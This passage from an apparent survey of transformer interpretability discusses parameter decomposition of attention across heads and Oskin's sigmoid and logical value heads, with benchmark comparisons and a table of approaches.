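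The researchers applied the method to a model with 67 million weights and four layers of six heads each. About 10,000 parts were in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at any one position. Using all the parts but leaving out the remainders raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping just the necessary parts raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. After 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, the altered model's predictions still bore some relation to the original's, but the researchers say it is "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more. The parts are therefore a useful approximation to the model's mechanisms, but may not match them exactly.

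The query matrices of all heads in a layer form one large matrix, and so do the key matrices, so a part can extend over several heads. For head $h$, the attention score before scaling becomes

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot r_c)\,\big(u_c^h \cdot u_{c'}^h\big)\,(r_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $c$ runs over query parts, $c'$ runs over key parts, and $u_c^h$ is the portion of $u_c$ that belongs to head $h$. (The formula leaves out the rotation for token order, which acts on the middle factor, and the small remainders.) All heads use the same reading directions, but the middle factor differs from head to head. The second layer, which the researchers number 1 and study most closely, has 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, which gives 720 possible pairs.

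Most query and key parts in this layer have some weight in every head. The researchers caution that this is only weak evidence of shared computation. A nonzero weight in a head doesn't mean that the part does anything there. In one of their examples, a query part for verbs such as "is" and "seems" pairs with a key part for the word "it", apparently to detect phrases such as "it is likely". The pair works mainly in head 3, a little in head 5 and hardly at all in the others.

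The evidence is much better for attention to the previous token. One query part is necessary on 97% of tokens, and one key part on nearly 100%. Their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing this query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect. The heads seem to read largely different parts of the vectors they attend to, so sharing an attention rule may let the layer carry forward more information than one head could, though the measurements for this are less conclusive.

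The same query part also pairs with a key part for punctuation, line breaks and brackets. Some heads use this pair to attend to the most recent such token, and others to more distant ones. The pair accounts for some of the attention that the layer's main previous-token head gives to tokens other than the previous one.

There is good evidence for this kind of spreading, at least in one small model, but it doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard. An analyst who looked only at the main previous-token head would correctly identify what it does. The method also favours shared parts, because its penalties count a part once however many heads it covers. Even if several heads each attended to the previous token independently, one part spanning all of them would be penalised less than a separate part for each head. The ablation shows that the heads depend on a common reading direction, but it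 doesn't show that any of them can be understood only alongside the others.

### Training attention to be readable

One could also change the architecture so that heads are easier to interpret from the start. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, first tried to make a head's output readable by tying it to the vocabulary. This failed because the heads could reduce the training loss by always promoting common words, so their values became constant regardless of the input.

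Oskin then constrained what a head detects and left the output matrix free. In the simplest version, the head passes its values through a sigmoid function:

$$V = \sigma(X W_V)$$

A sigmoid keeps each of a head's value channels between 0 and 1, so a channel can represent how strongly a property is present at a token. Because the sigmoid acts on each channel separately, the channels become part of the network's structure, as neurons are. A second version lets heads compute the logical operations "A and B" and "A and not B".

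Training can penalise values above zero, values in the middle of the range, or both. In an ordinary head, the model could reduce the penalty on values above zero by shrinking the values and enlarging $W_O$ to compensate, but a sigmoid between the values and $W_O$ prevents this.

Across 15 combinations of design and penalty in models with 125 million weights, between 38% and 62% of channels varied with context and were clearly on or off for most tokens. The share was highest in the deeper layers. The penalties train channels to be on or off, so finding that they are is unsurprising and doesn't show that they mean anything. Oskin could name about half of a sample of these channels from the tokens that activate them, including one for people and one for abstract concepts such as "mind" and "love".

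Oskin describes the models as being on a par with a conventional one. The results for some of the designs are less reassuring. In the table, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and lower perplexity is better:

| Heads changed | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 109 | 41.2% |
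| Half, sigmoid, both penalties | 25.7% | 113 | 38.8% |
| All, sigmoid, both penalties | 23.1% | 146 | 37.9% |
| Half, logical, first penalty only | 27.3% | 94 | 39.0% |
| All, logical, second penalty only | 23.7% | 144 | 38.5% |

All six versions that changed every head did worse than the conventional model on both LAMBADA measures, and all 15 versions did worse on ARC-Easy. Oskin trained each version only once, so chance could explain any single difference, but the consistency suggests that the changes do hurt performance. The gap may also widen with training. Oskin combined logical attention heads with a more interpretable MLP and tracked two versions longer than the rest. After one pass through the training data, their perplexities were 0.5% and 6% above the conventional model's. After a second pass, they were 21% and 26% above it.

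A function can still spread over several heads in this design because the output matrix can combine channels from any of them. Oskin doesn't test whether it does. An analyst can read what each channel detects but still has to work out what the head writes in response.

### Compared with reading a head's own weights

Unlike reading a head's OV matrix, each of these alternatives requires training on text. In return, each offers something that a single head's matrix can't provide:

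| Approach | What it keeps or adds | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoders | Features that combine all heads, with each head's contribution on a given prompt | A fixed link between a function and particular heads; an account of where heads attend |
| Multi-token transcoders | The model's own attention patterns, with a fixed combination of heads for each feature | The original OV matrices; an account of where heads attend |
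| Lorsa | Attention, reading and writing in one unit | All of the original weights; fully independent query and key matrices |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | The original weights, in parts that can span heads | The head as a unit; so far, evidence from models larger than 67 million weights |
| Sigmoid or logical values | Exact weights, and channels that are part of the model's structure | Use on existing models; a readable output; probably some accuracy |

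Among the methods that work on existing models, parameter decomposition is the closest to weight-based analysis. Once training has found the parts, an analyst can calculate from the weights alone how strongly any query part interacts with any key part in each head and at each distance. Determining whether the interaction raises or lowers attention also requires knowing the usual sign of each part's activation on real text.

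If functions like the one split between heads A and B turn out to be common, they will mainly weaken negative findings. A high relation score would still show that a head's own weights contain the mapping, whatever other heads do, but a low score in every head could mean either that the model lacks the mapping or that it splits the mapping among several heads.
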